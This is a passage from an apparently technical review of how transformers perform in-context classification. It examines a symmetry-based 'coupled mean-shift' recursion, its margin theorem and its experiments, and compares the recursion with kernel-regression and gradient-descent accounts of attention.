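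Lutz and colleagues find that the simplified models match the unconstrained transformer less closely when $\delta$ is fixed at $-1/K$, although the calculation above implies that fixing it should not worsen the match. They compare the probabilities that the models give to the correct class, using $R^2$, which reaches 1 when two sets of numbers match perfectly. $R^2$ is about 0.96 with three numbers per matrix and falls to about 0.9 with two, after $\delta$ is fixed, a drop they call modest.

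Either the other numbers also changed or the two comparisons differ in some other way. Lutz and colleagues say they "project" the learned matrices onto the simpler form, but they don't give a fitting procedure. Least squares, the usual choice, would not cause the drop. The centering matrix and the matrix of ones are orthogonal, so a least-squares fit gives the same $\gamma$ whether or not $\delta$ is free. In both cases, $\gamma$ is the average diagonal entry of the label block minus the average off-diagonal entry.

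A fit to the diagonal entries alone would behave differently. If the trained $\delta$ were −0.30 instead of −0.33, forcing it to −1/3 while preserving the diagonal would raise $\gamma$ by 5%, and such changes could accumulate over five layers. There is no evidence that Lutz and colleagues used such a fit, and the fall in $R^2$ remains unexplained. Changing only $\delta$ in the extracted model and recomputing the probabilities would show whether the centering contributes to the fall.

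Training arrives at $\delta \approx -1/K$ even though the coefficient has no effect. A plausible explanation is that the weights start small and the gradient never pushes them away from centering. In the first layer, adding the same vector to all three label rows of $W_K$ shifts all of a token's scores equally, which leaves the loss unchanged. Plain gradient descent would therefore keep the sum of these rows exactly where it started, near zero. The rows of the label block of $W_{QK}$ then also sum to almost zero, so if the block has the form $\gamma(I_K + \delta\,\mathbf{1}_K\mathbf{1}_K^\top)$, $\delta$ must be close to $-1/K$.

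*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2026) derives conservation laws, which identify quantities that stay constant during training, for a simplified linear transformer that performs regression. Such a law would hold only approximately for the models of Lutz and colleagues, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. If the explanation is right, the centered labels are a by-product of small initial weights, and the algorithm doesn't need them on this task.

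### Patterns that emerge without enforced symmetry

He and colleagues train a single layer of softmax attention without any symmetry constraint. The layer has one or more heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel and have their outputs added together. Each prompt contains 40 points, each with five Gaussian features $x$ and a number $y = \langle \beta, x\rangle$ plus noise, where the hidden vector $\beta$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict the number for a new point. Training starts from standard random weights and runs for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each.

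In every head, the part of the query-key product that links features with features becomes a multiple of the identity, $\omega I_d$. The entries that let the query's features attend to the examples' answers go to zero. Of the weights that write the prediction, only a single number $\mu$ remains, and it multiplies the answers. This pattern appears early in training and persists. Rotation symmetry allows exactly this pattern. Applied to this task, the half-turn argument leaves two free numbers per head if we ignore the unread weights, and He and colleagues find two, $\omega$ and $\mu$.

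With these weights, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{\omega_h \langle x_i, x\rangle}}{\sum_m e^{\omega_h \langle x_m, x\rangle}}.$$

A single head computes a weighted average of the known answers, giving more weight to points more similar to the query, and multiplies it by $\mu$. This is a form of kernel regression. He and colleagues find $\omega \approx 0.52$ for one head. With two heads, the trained model has one positive and one negative head, with $\omega$ about 0.13 and −0.13 and $\mu$ about 3.5 and −3.5.

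When $\omega$ is small, the softmax weights are nearly linear in the dot products, and the two heads together give approximately

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{n}\sum_i y_i\,\langle x_i - \bar x,\, x\rangle,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the context points. Apart from the subtraction of $\bar x$, this is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero, with a step size of $2\mu\omega \approx 0.9$. The two-head model makes smaller errors than the one-head model, and its errors closely follow those of gradient descent.

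Every head in both models has the same pattern of zeros and identity blocks. The models differ in the number of heads and in the values of $\omega$ and $\mu$, and He and colleagues describe one as a kernel regressor and the other as a version of gradient descent. The same pattern is therefore compatible with procedures that researchers classify as different algorithms.

Adding heads also brings back some ambiguity in the weights. In a four-head model, He and colleagues found one positive head, two negative heads that together match the negative head of the two-head model, and one head with weights near zero. The four-head model makes almost the same predictions as the two-head model. Two heads with the same $\omega$ can split $\mu$ between them in any proportion, so the function determines only the sum of their $\mu$ values. The models of Lutz and colleagues don't have this ambiguity because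 they have one head per layer.

The pattern also changes when the data lose their symmetry. He and colleagues trained models on features with unequal variances and correlations, so rotating the data changes their distribution. The trained query-key weights then reflected the covariance structure of the features instead of a multiple of the identity, and the predictor resembled gradient descent scaled differently in different directions.

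*On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for classification. In the two-class version, each class is a Gaussian whose mean changes with every prompt, and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Lambda$. The model has one layer of linear attention, without a softmax. Shen and colleagues fix most of its weights at 0 or 1 and train only a matrix $W$ that links features with features. The zeros between features and labels are therefore an assumption, whereas those of He and colleagues emerged in training.

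With the labels written as 1 and −1, the model's probability for class 1 is

$$\hat p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\Big(\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big) W x\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With many examples, the average in brackets approaches half the difference between the two class means. Shen and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly convex in $W$ and has a single minimum, which gradient descent approaches at a rate that shrinks the error by a constant factor per step. As the prompts get longer, the best $W$ approaches $2\Lambda^{-1}$, with an error proportional to $1/N$. The model then approximates linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that adjusts for the spread of the features before comparing a point with the class means.

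The symmetry argument that fails for deep transformers works here because the minimum is unique. If $\Lambda$ is the identity, the task has full rotation symmetry, so the best $W$ must be a multiple of the identity for prompts of any length. This follows without calculating the loss, but finding the multiple does require a calculation, which shows that it approaches 2 as prompts get longer. If two features instead have variances of 1 and 4, the best $W$ approaches a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. The smaller weight on the more variable feature is evidence about the method that the identity case can't provide.

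### The same pattern on four tasks

Lutz and colleagues retrain their transformers on three variations of the original task and find the same groups of weights each time. They take this as confirmation that the models share a mechanism, and write that the extracted rule "*predicts* the inference-time mechanism that re-emerges across tasks". All four tasks, however, have the same symmetries:

- *Linear classification.* The points are Gaussian and the hidden class directions are uniformly random, as before.
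- *Noisy labels.* Each context label has a 30% chance of changing to a random wrong class. The noise doesn't depend on the features and favors no class.
- *Nearest centroid.* Each class has a randomly drawn center, and a point belongs to the class with the closest one. Centers and points come from the same Gaussian distribution, and rotations preserve distances.
- *Partly labelled prompts.* Only some of the examples have labels, and the rest have zeros in the label entries. Each point also shifts slightly toward its class direction. The shift rotates with the data, and renaming the classes leaves a row of zeros unchanged.

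Any model whose layers respect these symmetries has matrices from the same three-number family, whichever of the tasks it solves. The training method also pushes the weights of all four symmetrized models toward the larger six-number family. We would therefore expect the repeated block pattern even if the models used different procedures. The pattern does show that training reached weights compatible with rotation symmetry in each case, which the permutations did not guarantee.

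The family is broad. It includes the layer from the opening example, which takes a vote among similar points and never moves the features ($\gamma = 0$ and $\alpha' = 0$). It also includes layers with a negative $\alpha'$, which push points away from the average of their neighbors, and even a layer with all weights equal to zero, which does nothing. The shared algorithmic motif that Lutz and colleagues describe is close to the general form of any layer in this architecture that respects the symmetries. Whether two models do the same thing within that form depends on the learned numbers, including their signs, their relative sizes and how they change from layer to layer.

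Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers differ between tasks ("task-specific parameter schedules"), but their argument for a common mechanism is based on how the weights are grouped and what role each group plays. A more demanding test would transfer the numbers learned on one task to a model for another and measure how much accuracy that model loses. Another would use a task with less symmetry, such as one whose features have unequal variance. Symmetry would then permit a larger family of matrices, and training could produce a pattern that symmetry did not already dictate.

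The partly labelled prompts offer a third test, because the centering coefficient does matter there. The label entries of a labelled example sum to 1 and those of an unlabelled example sum to 0, so the term with $\delta$ no longer cancels. Without centering, a labelled example in the first layer gives a label score of $\gamma$ to its own class and 0 to rival classes and unlabelled points. With centering and three classes, the scores are $\tfrac{2}{3}\gamma$ for its own class, 0 for unlabelled points and $-\tfrac{1}{3}\gamma$ for rival classes. If $\gamma$ is positive, the example then attends less to a known rival than to an unlabelled point with the same features, which might still belong to its own class. A value of $\delta$ near $-1/3$ would therefore be evidence about how the model uses labels on this task, but not on the other three.

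## The update rule read off the weights

Only four numbers remain in each layer, so the attention equations are short enough to follow by hand. Substituting the block matrices into them gives the extracted recursion, the layer-by-layer rule that Lutz and colleagues propose as the model's algorithm.

### Deriving the recursion

Split row $z_i$ into its features $x_i$ and its label entries $y_i$, and write $y_i^c$ for the label entries minus their average. Since $W_{QK}$ has zeros between features and labels, the score $z_i W_{QK} z_j^\top$ separates into two parts:

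$$s_{ij} = \alpha\,\langle x_i, x_j\rangle + \gamma\,\langle y_i^c, y_j^c\rangle.$$

The matrix centers the labels only once, but centering a second time changes nothing, so we can write both label vectors as centered. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, as before. Multiplying row $j$ by $W_{VP}$ gives $\alpha' x_j$ in the feature columns and $\gamma' y_j^c$ in the label columns. The skip connection adds the weighted sum of these rows to the old row, so

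$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha' \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \gamma' \sum_j a_{ij}\, y_j^c.$$

The mask restricts $j$ to the context examples. The same attention weights update both features and labels, and the same equations apply to the context examples and the query. Each layer updates all tokens at once, using the values from the previous layer.

The four scalars, which differ from layer to layer, have separate jobs:

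- $\alpha$ sets how much attention depends on the alignment of two points' features.
- $\gamma$ sets how much it depends on the agreement of their labels.
- $\alpha'$ sets how far the features move.
- $\gamma'$ sets how much label evidence a token picks up.

The query starts with zeros in its label entries, so $\gamma$ has no effect on it in the first layer. If $\alpha$ were zero, the query would attend to all examples equally and its first prediction would be the most common class.

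The query's final class scores are simply the sum of what it picked up in each layer:

$$y_{\text{query}} = \sum_{\ell} \gamma'_\ell \sum_j a_{\text{query},j,\ell}\; y_{j,\ell}^c.$$

Each layer computes a weighted vote among the context examples, giving more weight to those more similar to the query, and the model adds up the votes. A one-layer model computes a single vote, much like the layer in the opening example. In a model with more layers, the features and labels change before each new vote, so the weights change too.

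### A worked example

In this example, the context has two points, (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 2, with centered labels (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The query is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first point. We set the scalars $(\alpha, \gamma, \alpha', \gamma')$ to (1, 5, 0.08, 0.1), the values in one of Lutz and colleagues' simulations.

The first context point's score with itself is 1 from the features plus 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 from the labels, or 3.5 in total. Its score with the second point is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. The softmax then puts 99.75% of the first point's attention on itself and 0.25% on the second point. The query has no label yet, so its scores are just the dot products 0.8 and 0.6, and its attention weights are 0.550 and 0.450.

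The features then move as follows:

- The first context point goes from (1, 0) to (1.0798, 0.0002), and the second mirrors it.
- The query goes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8 + 0.08 × 0.550, 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.450) = (0.844, 0.636).

The first context point's label entries go from (1, 0) to (1.050, −0.050). The query's entries go from (0, 0) to 0.1 × (0.550 − 0.450) × (0.5, −0.5) = (0.005, −0.005). The prediction is class 1, which is correct, but its probability is only 50.2%.

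As the step is repeated with the same scalars, the labels gradually come to matter more than the features. The columns below split the difference between the query's score with the class 1 example and its score with the class 2 example (class 1 minus class 2). The second column gives the part from features, and the third gives the part from labels.

| Layer | Score difference from features | Score difference from labels | Attention on the class 1 example | Query's label entries after the layer |
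|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.550 | (0.005, −0.005) |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.569 | (0.013, −0.013) |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.153 | 0.601 | (0.025, −0.025) |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.330 | 0.653 | (0.045, −0.045) |
| 5 | 0.366 | 0.660 | 0.736 | (0.080, −0.080) |

The features determine the first vote, which gives the query a weak label. The query then attends more to examples with that label, and this strengthens the label. By the fourth layer, this feedback contributes more than the features do. The feedback would also strengthen a wrong first vote, so with these scalars, later layers have little chance to correct an early mistake.

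### Mean shift with labels

Lutz and colleagues call the rule a "coupled mean-shift", and the conference also lists the work as *Symmetry Reveals the In-Context Classifier*, with the subtitle "Transformers Implement Mean-Shift Dynamics". Mean shift is a classical method for finding clusters in unlabeled data. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on every data point and adds the bumps up to estimate how densely the data fill each region. It then replaces each point $x$ with a weighted average of the data,

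$$m(x) = \frac{\sum_j k(x, x_j)\, x_j}{\sum_j k(x, x_j)},$$

where $k$ is the height at $x$ of the bump on $x_j$. Repeating this moves every point uphill to a peak in the density, and points that reach the same peak form a cluster. The user does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

*FLSL* (2023) had already shown that the mean-shift update has the same form as self-attention, and used the connection to train image models without labels. With a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, the mean-shift and attention weights are identical if all data points have the same length and $\alpha = 1/h^2$. If lengths differ, dot products favor longer points. For example, the point (1, 0) has a score of 1 with itself but 3 with the point (3, 0), so attention gives more weight to the distant point, while a Gaussian kernel would give it less.

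The extracted recursion also differs from mean shift by including labels in its similarity, so two examples of the same class can attend to each other even when their features are far apart. It also adds the average to the point, whereas mean shift replaces the point with the average. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making language models faster, notes this second difference too and suggests that attention may supply only the change in $x$, while the skip connection supplies $x$ itself.

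Adding the average has a larger effect than it may seem. Suppose a class has two examples at (1, 0) and (3, 0), which attend to each other and themselves equally. Mean shift moves both to (2, 0). The recursion with $\alpha' = 0.08$ moves them to (1.16, 0) and (3.16, 0), which are as far apart as before. Their average has moved from 2 to 2.16, so they are closer together only relative to their distance from the origin. The update can be written as

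$$x + \alpha' m(x) = (1+\alpha')\left[\frac{1}{1+\alpha'}\,x + \frac{\alpha'}{1+\alpha'}\,m(x)\right],$$

which is a small mean-shift step (7.4% of the way to the average when $\alpha' = 0.08$) followed by an enlargement of the whole picture by 8%.

When $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are positive, two points with the same label entries never get closer in absolute terms. This is because the average $m(x)$ is then the gradient of a convex function of $x$, so the difference between two points' averages never has a negative dot product with the difference between the points themselves. Lutz and colleagues' plain-language summary describes the procedure as moving related examples and the test point "closer to the right class group", which is true only after correcting for the enlargement. The correction doesn't change a point's direction, but the enlargement affects later layers because longer vectors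 have larger dot products and therefore sharper attention.

There is also a mathematical theory of how attention makes tokens cluster. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) and *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) treat tokens as particles that attract one another. In Rigollet's simplified model, the tokens have no labels, a normalization step keeps them on a sphere, and each layer changes them so little that moving through the layers acts like continuous time. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point, though they can first spend a long time in several separate clusters.

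With a single cluster, the model could no longer tell the classes apart. The label term in the extracted recursion works against this by making examples attend mainly to their own class. Five layers may also be too few for the final collapse to matter. The theory doesn't settle either point, because the recursion has no normalization and uses different scalars in each layer. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) calls weights that vary from layer to layer difficult to study in full generality and analyzes the case where they are constant.

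### The margin-growth theorem

Lutz and colleagues prove that some settings of the scalars make the recursion classify correctly, given well-separated data. Their theorem uses two margins. The query margin $\Delta_0$ is the smallest dot product between the query and an example of its own class, minus the largest between the query and an example of another class. The context margin $\Gamma_0$ compares the examples in the same way. It is the smallest dot product between two examples of the query's class, minus the largest between one of these and an example of another class. The conditions, some of which appear only in the supporting lemma and the proof, are:

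1. The recursion is in the label-driven limit, where $\gamma/\alpha$ is so large that context examples attend only to their own class. The query still follows the full rule.
2. The scalars are positive and the same in every layer, with $\alpha' < 1$.
3. Both margins are positive.
4. No feature vector is longer than 1 at the start.
5. Every class has the same number of examples.
6. The scalar $\alpha$ is large enough that
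$$\alpha\Delta_0 \ge \log K + \log\!\left(1 + \frac{2}{\min(\Delta_0, \Gamma_0)}\right).$$

Under these conditions, the query margin after $\ell$ layers is at least $\Delta_0(1+\alpha')^\ell$. The proof shows that a query with margin $\Delta$ places at most a fraction $Ke^{-\alpha\Delta}$ of its attention on wrong classes. If this fraction is small enough, the pull toward the correct class outweighs the pull toward the wrong ones, so the margin grows and the fraction shrinks in the next layer.

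For three classes and margins of 0.5, condition 6 requires $\alpha \ge (\log 3 + \log 5)/0.5 \approx 5.4$. For margins of 0.1, it requires $\alpha$ to be at least about 41. A large enough $\alpha$ can therefore compensate for small margins, as Lutz and colleagues point out, but not for negative ones.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the recursion to work. In the worked example, the query margin is 0.2 and the context margin is 1, so the theorem would require $\alpha$ to be at least 15.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the query margin still grew by more than 8% per layer, and the prediction was correct throughout.

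A second part of the theorem concerns the query's label entries. It states that after

$$\ell \ge \left\lceil \frac{1}{\alpha'}\log\frac{\log(4K)}{\alpha\Delta_0} \right\rceil$$

layers, the correct class leads every other class by at least $(1+\gamma')^\ell/2$. This cannot hold in early layers. With three classes, margins of 0.5 and $\alpha = 5.5$, the formula gives no waiting period, so for $\gamma' = 0.1$ the lead after one layer should be at least 0.55. But the query's label entries start at zero, and one layer can add at most $\gamma' = 0.1$ to the lead. The argument in the proof supports the same exponential growth with a smaller constant, a lead of at least $\tfrac{\gamma'}{2}(1+\gamma')^{\ell-1}$ once the query gives most of its attention to the correct class. For a model with only five layers, the constant matters more than the growth rate.

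### Do the training prompts meet the conditions?

We can always shrink the data to fit the limit on length, because dividing all features by $r$ and multiplying $\alpha$ by $r^2$ leaves every attention weight unchanged. In a typical prompt with 65 points and seven Gaussian features, the longest vector has length roughly 4, so an $\alpha$ of 5.4 on the shrunken data corresponds to about 0.3 on the original data.

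The separation condition is a much bigger problem. With three classes, a point's label depends only on its projection onto the plane containing $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_1 - w_3$. The other five dimensions don't affect the class but contribute to every dot product. If the three classes are equally common, the average dot product is about 1.1 for two examples of the same class and −0.5 for two examples of different classes. Both dot products have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so their distributions overlap heavily.

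Of 64 examples, about 21 share the query's class. They form 210 pairs with each other and about 900 pairs with examples of other classes. For the context margin to be positive, the smallest of the 210 dot products would have to exceed the largest of the 900. The two distributions overlap so much that this would essentially never happen. The query margin fails for the same reason, because it requires all 21 examples of the correct class to align better with the query than any of the other 43.

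Longer prompts make the conditions even harder to meet, because each new example can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum. But more examples also make the classification task easier. The separation that the theorem assumes therefore does not explain why the transformers succeed on these prompts.

Lutz and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not need separated data. In the label-driven limit, every context example stays on the correct side of the class borders, and the class averages $\mu_c$ move apart in the sense that

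$$\sum_{c \neq c'} \langle w_c - w_{c'},\, \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rangle$$

increases in every layer. This applies to prompts without a margin. However, multiplying all features by 1.08 would also increase the sum, without making any point easier to classify. The result also covers only the context examples, whose labels the model already has. It leaves open whether the query ends up with the correct class.

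### Are the learned scalars in the analyzed regime?

The theorems cover the part of the family of rules with constant positive scalars and labels that dominate attention. Lutz and colleagues say the family "contains parameterizations" that implement a classification rule, which is weaker than saying training finds them. They do not list the learned scalars or the ratio $\gamma/\alpha$ for each layer.

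The trained five-layer model is unlikely to use the scalars from the simulation. The difference between any two label entries of a context example is at most 1 at the start and grows by a factor of at most $1+\gamma'$ per layer. After five layers, the query's label entry for one class can therefore exceed its entry for another by at most $(1+\gamma')^5 - 1$, or 0.61 when $\gamma' = 0.1$. With three classes, the predicted class then has a probability of at most 48%. A larger $\gamma'$ would allow more confident predictions, which could reduce the training loss of a model that is right on most prompts.

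It is also unclear whether a ratio of $\gamma/\alpha = 5$ would count as label-driven on the training data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 5$, a same-class example scores 5 higher than a different-class example with equal features. In seven dimensions, a typical point's dot products with other points have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so differences of 5 between them are not rare, and features would often override labels. The ratio works better in the two-dimensional simulations, where dot products vary less.

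This would be easy to check, because the five-layer model has only 20 scalars and the code is public. One could retrain the model, print the scalars and measure the share of attention that context examples give to other classes. If that share is large or some scalars are negative, the recursion could still describe the model correctly, but the theorems and the picture of steadily separating clusters would not explain why it works.

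### Noisy labels and nearest centroids

Lutz and colleagues predict from the recursion that transformers can also solve the three variations of the task. They expect the rule to work even when 30% of the labels are wrong, because it averages over many examples, so correct labels reinforce one another and wrong ones mostly cancel.

A short calculation supports the averaging argument. With three equally common classes, the examples labeled A are 70% true A's, 15% B's and 15% C's. The true class averages $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ sum to zero, so the average of the examples labeled A is $0.7\mu_A + 0.15(\mu_B + \mu_C) = 0.55\mu_A$. This average is shorter than $\mu_A$ but points in the same direction.

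The label-driven limit, however, handles noisy labels poorly. In that limit, context examples never change class, so a mislabeled example keeps its wrong label through all layers and moves with the wrong group. A model could correct such labels only by giving features more influence, which means a smaller $\gamma/\alpha$. If trained models use the recursion this way, the ratio should be lower with noisy labels than with clean ones. This prediction is more specific than predicting that the block pattern will return, which symmetry already favors.

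For the nearest-centroid task, Lutz and colleagues also ran the recursion itself, with scalars (1, 5, 0.05, 0.2), and found that it recovered the correct groups. They present this as an extension to nonlinear classification, but the task is closer to the original than that suggests. Write $c_k$ for the center of class $k$. Since

$$\|x - c_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\langle c_k, x\rangle + \|c_k\|^2,$$

the closest center is the one with the largest value of $\langle c_k, x\rangle - \tfrac12\|c_k\|^2$. Apart from the different lengths of the centers, the only change from the original rule is the constant $\tfrac12\|c_k\|^2$, which shifts the borders away from the origin. The border between any two classes is still flat.

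The recursion handles this shift simply. A query at the origin has a dot product of zero with every example, so its first vote just counts the examples in each class. The data are densest around the origin, so the class that contains the origin usually has the most examples and wins the vote.

### Learning from unlabeled points

The most interesting test uses prompts in which most examples have no label. Lutz and colleagues fixed the number of labeled points at 8 and added 0, 8, 24 or 120 unlabeled ones. The data had three classes and seven features, and the transformer had five layers. They also moved each point 0.5 in the direction of its class vector. If the class vectors are perpendicular, this opens a gap about 0.7 wide between neighboring classes, which is small compared with the spread within each class.

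The shift is essential because, in the original task, the points come from the same Gaussian distribution whatever the hidden vectors are, so no method could learn about the borders from unlabeled points. After the shift, the gaps between classes show where the borders are.

The transformer's accuracy rose from about 72% with no unlabeled points to over 85% with 120. The accuracy of logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which use only the 8 labeled points, stayed flat, at about 75% for the support vector machine.

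The recursion suggests that unlabeled points could help by passing labels to the query indirectly. In the first layer, an unlabeled point picks up a weak label from the labeled points it aligns with. In the next layer, the query can attend to that point and collect the label. This takes at least two layers because, in a single layer, the unlabeled points still have zeros in their label entries, so they dilute all the class scores equally and cannot change which one is highest. A simple test of the recursion would be to check a one-layer model, which should gain no accuracy from unlabeled points if the recursion is correct.

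Lutz and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the unlabeled points' positions or just from the extra tokens by replacing those points with random draws from a standard Gaussian. The transformer lost its advantage and did only about as well as the support vector machine. This is good evidence that the model uses the geometry of the unlabeled points, but weaker evidence for the recursion, because any method that learns from unlabeled data would lose its advantage if it received noise instead.

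Lutz and colleagues also compared the transformer with label spreading, a standard method that connects nearby points in a graph and passes labels along the connections. Label spreading did worse than the classifiers that ignored the unlabeled points. They attribute this to the difficulty of choosing neighborhoods in high-dimensional Gaussian data, but their settings may have contributed. They used fixed settings and a fixed rule for the number of neighbors in label spreading, whereas they tuned the regularization strength of logistic regression and the support vector machine on validation data, choosing from seven values separately for each context size.

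One of the two versions scales each feature to a variance of one, then connects points with strength $e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2}$. In seven dimensions, the average squared distance between two points is then 14. At that distance the connection strength is below one millionth, so labels can spread only between unusually close neighbors. A wider kernel might have done much better. The transformer had also trained on a huge number of prompts from this same distribution. A stronger baseline would be a method that also uses the way the data are generated and estimates the class vectors from labeled and unlabeled points together.

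### Circles and spirals

Lutz and colleagues also ran the recursion with hand-picked scalars on two-dimensional data with more complicated shapes. It separated elongated clusters and, to their surprise, concentric circles. On two intertwined spirals, they found no scalars that separated the classes reliably. They say this is because the spirals' geometry overwhelms the labels and the two class averages nearly coincide.

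The second part of this explanation cannot be enough, because the averages of concentric circles coincide too. Separating the circles may also be easier than it sounds, since the context examples come with labels, although the query does not. Suppose many examples are spread evenly around an inner and an outer circle, with the same number on each. If an example has a score of $s$ with the query, the one opposite it on the circle has a score of $-s$. Together they get attention in proportion to $e^s + e^{-s}$, which increases with $|s|$, so the outer circle gets more attention because its scores are larger in magnitude.

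The query's first vote therefore goes to the outer circle, even if the query lies on the inner one. In the label-driven limit with constant positive scalars, later layers only reinforce that choice. The recursion can thus separate the labeled circles and still misclassify every new point on the inner circle.

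## Mean shift or gradient descent: different descriptions of the same computation

Lutz and colleagues compare their recursion to mean shift, but most earlier work describes in-context learning as gradient descent. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extends the gradient descent account to classification, using a single softmax attention layer and the same input format.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

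Suppose a linear classifier has a weight matrix $B$ and gives the point $x$ the class scores $B^\top x$, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If $B$ starts at zero, all $K$ classes have probability $1/K$. The usual training loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient for example $i$ is $x_i(p_i - y_i)^\top$, where $p_i$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y_i$ the one-hot label. One step of size $\eta$ on the average loss therefore gives the query $x$ the scores

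$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \tfrac1K\mathbf 1\Big)\,\langle x_i, x\rangle.$$

An attention layer without a softmax can compute this sum, because $W_{QK}$ can produce the dot products and $W_{VP}$ can copy the labels.

Kernel gradient descent replaces the dot product with a similarity function $k(x_i, x)$, called a kernel. A valid kernel is itself a dot product, but between transformed versions of the points, possibly with infinitely many coordinates. The derivation stays the same, so the scores become

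$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \tfrac1K\mathbf 1\Big)\,k(x_i, x).$$

Dragutinović and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ and assume that every point has length 1. The squared distance is then $2 - 2\langle x_i, x\rangle$, so the kernel equals $e^{\langle x_i,x\rangle/\sigma^2}$ times a constant. This is the numerator of a softmax weight. The denominator has to come from the step size, so they let it vary:

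$$\eta(x) = \frac{c\,n\,e^{1/\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{\langle x_m,x\rangle/\sigma^2}}.$$

Substituting this gives

$$c\sum_i \Big(y_i - \tfrac1K\mathbf 1\Big)\frac{e^{\langle x_i,x\rangle/\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{\langle x_m,x\rangle/\sigma^2}},$$

which one softmax attention layer can compute exactly.

They call $\eta(x)$ a "context-adaptive learning rate", but it depends on the query as well as the examples. Take the examples (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 2, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c = 0.1$. For the query (0.8, 0.6), the step size is 0.134. For (−0.6, −0.8), which is far from both examples, it is 0.545. Attention gives both queries the same class scores, because each query's dot product with the first example is 0.2 larger than with the second. With a fixed step size, the distant query's scores would be about a quarter of the first query's.

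Ordinary gradient descent fits one classifier and applies it to every query, so a method whose step size changes with the query is gradient descent only in a loose sense. The changing step size affects only the model's confidence, not the predicted class, because multiplying all of a query's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

### Experiments on the sphere

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether trained layers use this solution. For each prompt, they drew class vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 and assigned each point on the sphere to the class with the closest vector. The main experiment had five dimensions, five classes and 100 examples, with 20 from each class so that the model couldn't gain by guessing the most common label.

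They searched a grid for the values of $c$ and $\sigma^2$ that minimize the loss, then compared the resulting gradient step with a trained softmax layer. On 512 prompts, the two gave almost the same loss, entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and probability of the correct class. Their predictions were similarly sensitive to small changes in the query, in both direction and size. A trained layer without the softmax matched a step of ordinary linear gradient descent in the same way.

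The match was less complete in some other dimensions. In two dimensions, the attention was too sharp to compute the softmax layer's sensitivities reliably. In ten dimensions, the layer and the gradient step differed slightly, and the learned $c$ was still growing at the end of training.

They also read the two numbers directly from the weights of a three-dimensional model, which gave $c = 7.15$ and, in the notation of the recursion, $\alpha \approx 11$. With these numbers, the formula closely reproduced the layer. Lowering $c$ to 5 and $\alpha$ by about a fifth produced clearly larger differences, so the comparison can detect moderately wrong parameters.

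A further experiment separated the effects of the kernel's width and the varying step size. A softmax layer with the width fixed at $\sigma^2 = 1$ gained little from its varying step size. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width but a fixed step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, although its loss was higher. We would expect this if the varying step size affects only confidence. It lowers confidence where many examples, often from several classes, are near the query, and raises it where there are few.

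Some training runs produced a different solution, which Dragutinović and colleagues call elimination. The layer attends to the examples furthest from the query and subtracts their labels. This was rarer than attending to similar examples, but occurred more often when there were few classes. In the recursion's notation, both $\alpha$ and $\gamma'$ are negative. The corresponding similarity function, $-e^{-|\alpha|\langle x_i,x\rangle}$, is negative when a point is compared with itself, which is impossible for a kernel. So although elimination has the same pattern of weights, it is neither a step of this kernel gradient descent nor an average over similar points.

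### The two formulas at depth one

With one layer, the extracted recursion gives the query the class scores

$$\gamma'\sum_j \frac{e^{\alpha\langle x_j,x\rangle}}{\sum_m e^{\alpha\langle x_m,x\rangle}}\; y_j^c, \qquad y_j^c = y_j - \tfrac1K\mathbf 1.$$

This is the gradient step above with $\alpha = 1/\sigma^2$ and $\gamma' = c$. Dragutinović and colleagues write their final formula with $y_j$ instead of $y_j^c$. This adds the constant $c/K$ to every class score, which does not change the output of the final softmax.

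In gradient descent, the centered label is the residual, the difference between the correct label and the initial prediction of $1/K$ for every class. But centering has no effect on the transformer's predictions and may be a by-product of small initial weights, so it is weak evidence that the transformer performs gradient descent.

The points in Lutz and colleagues' work don't all have length 1, but the equivalence still holds. For positive $\alpha$, the function $e^{\alpha\langle x_j,x\rangle}$ is a valid kernel whatever the lengths of the points, so the layer performs a step of kernel gradient descent, though the kernel is not Gaussian.

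The weights, predictions, sensitivities and attention weights of a one-layer model therefore give no reason to prefer one description over the other, because both imply the same values for all of them. The close match that Dragutinović and colleagues found supports the one-layer recursion as strongly as it supports gradient descent.

"Mean shift" is arguably the less natural name at this depth. The moved features never reach the output, which is a weighted vote, a form of kernel regression. Lutz and colleagues accept that kernel regression is compatible with their findings, but say that the recursion goes beyond it by updating the representations repeatedly. Repeated updates require at least two layers.

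### A second step

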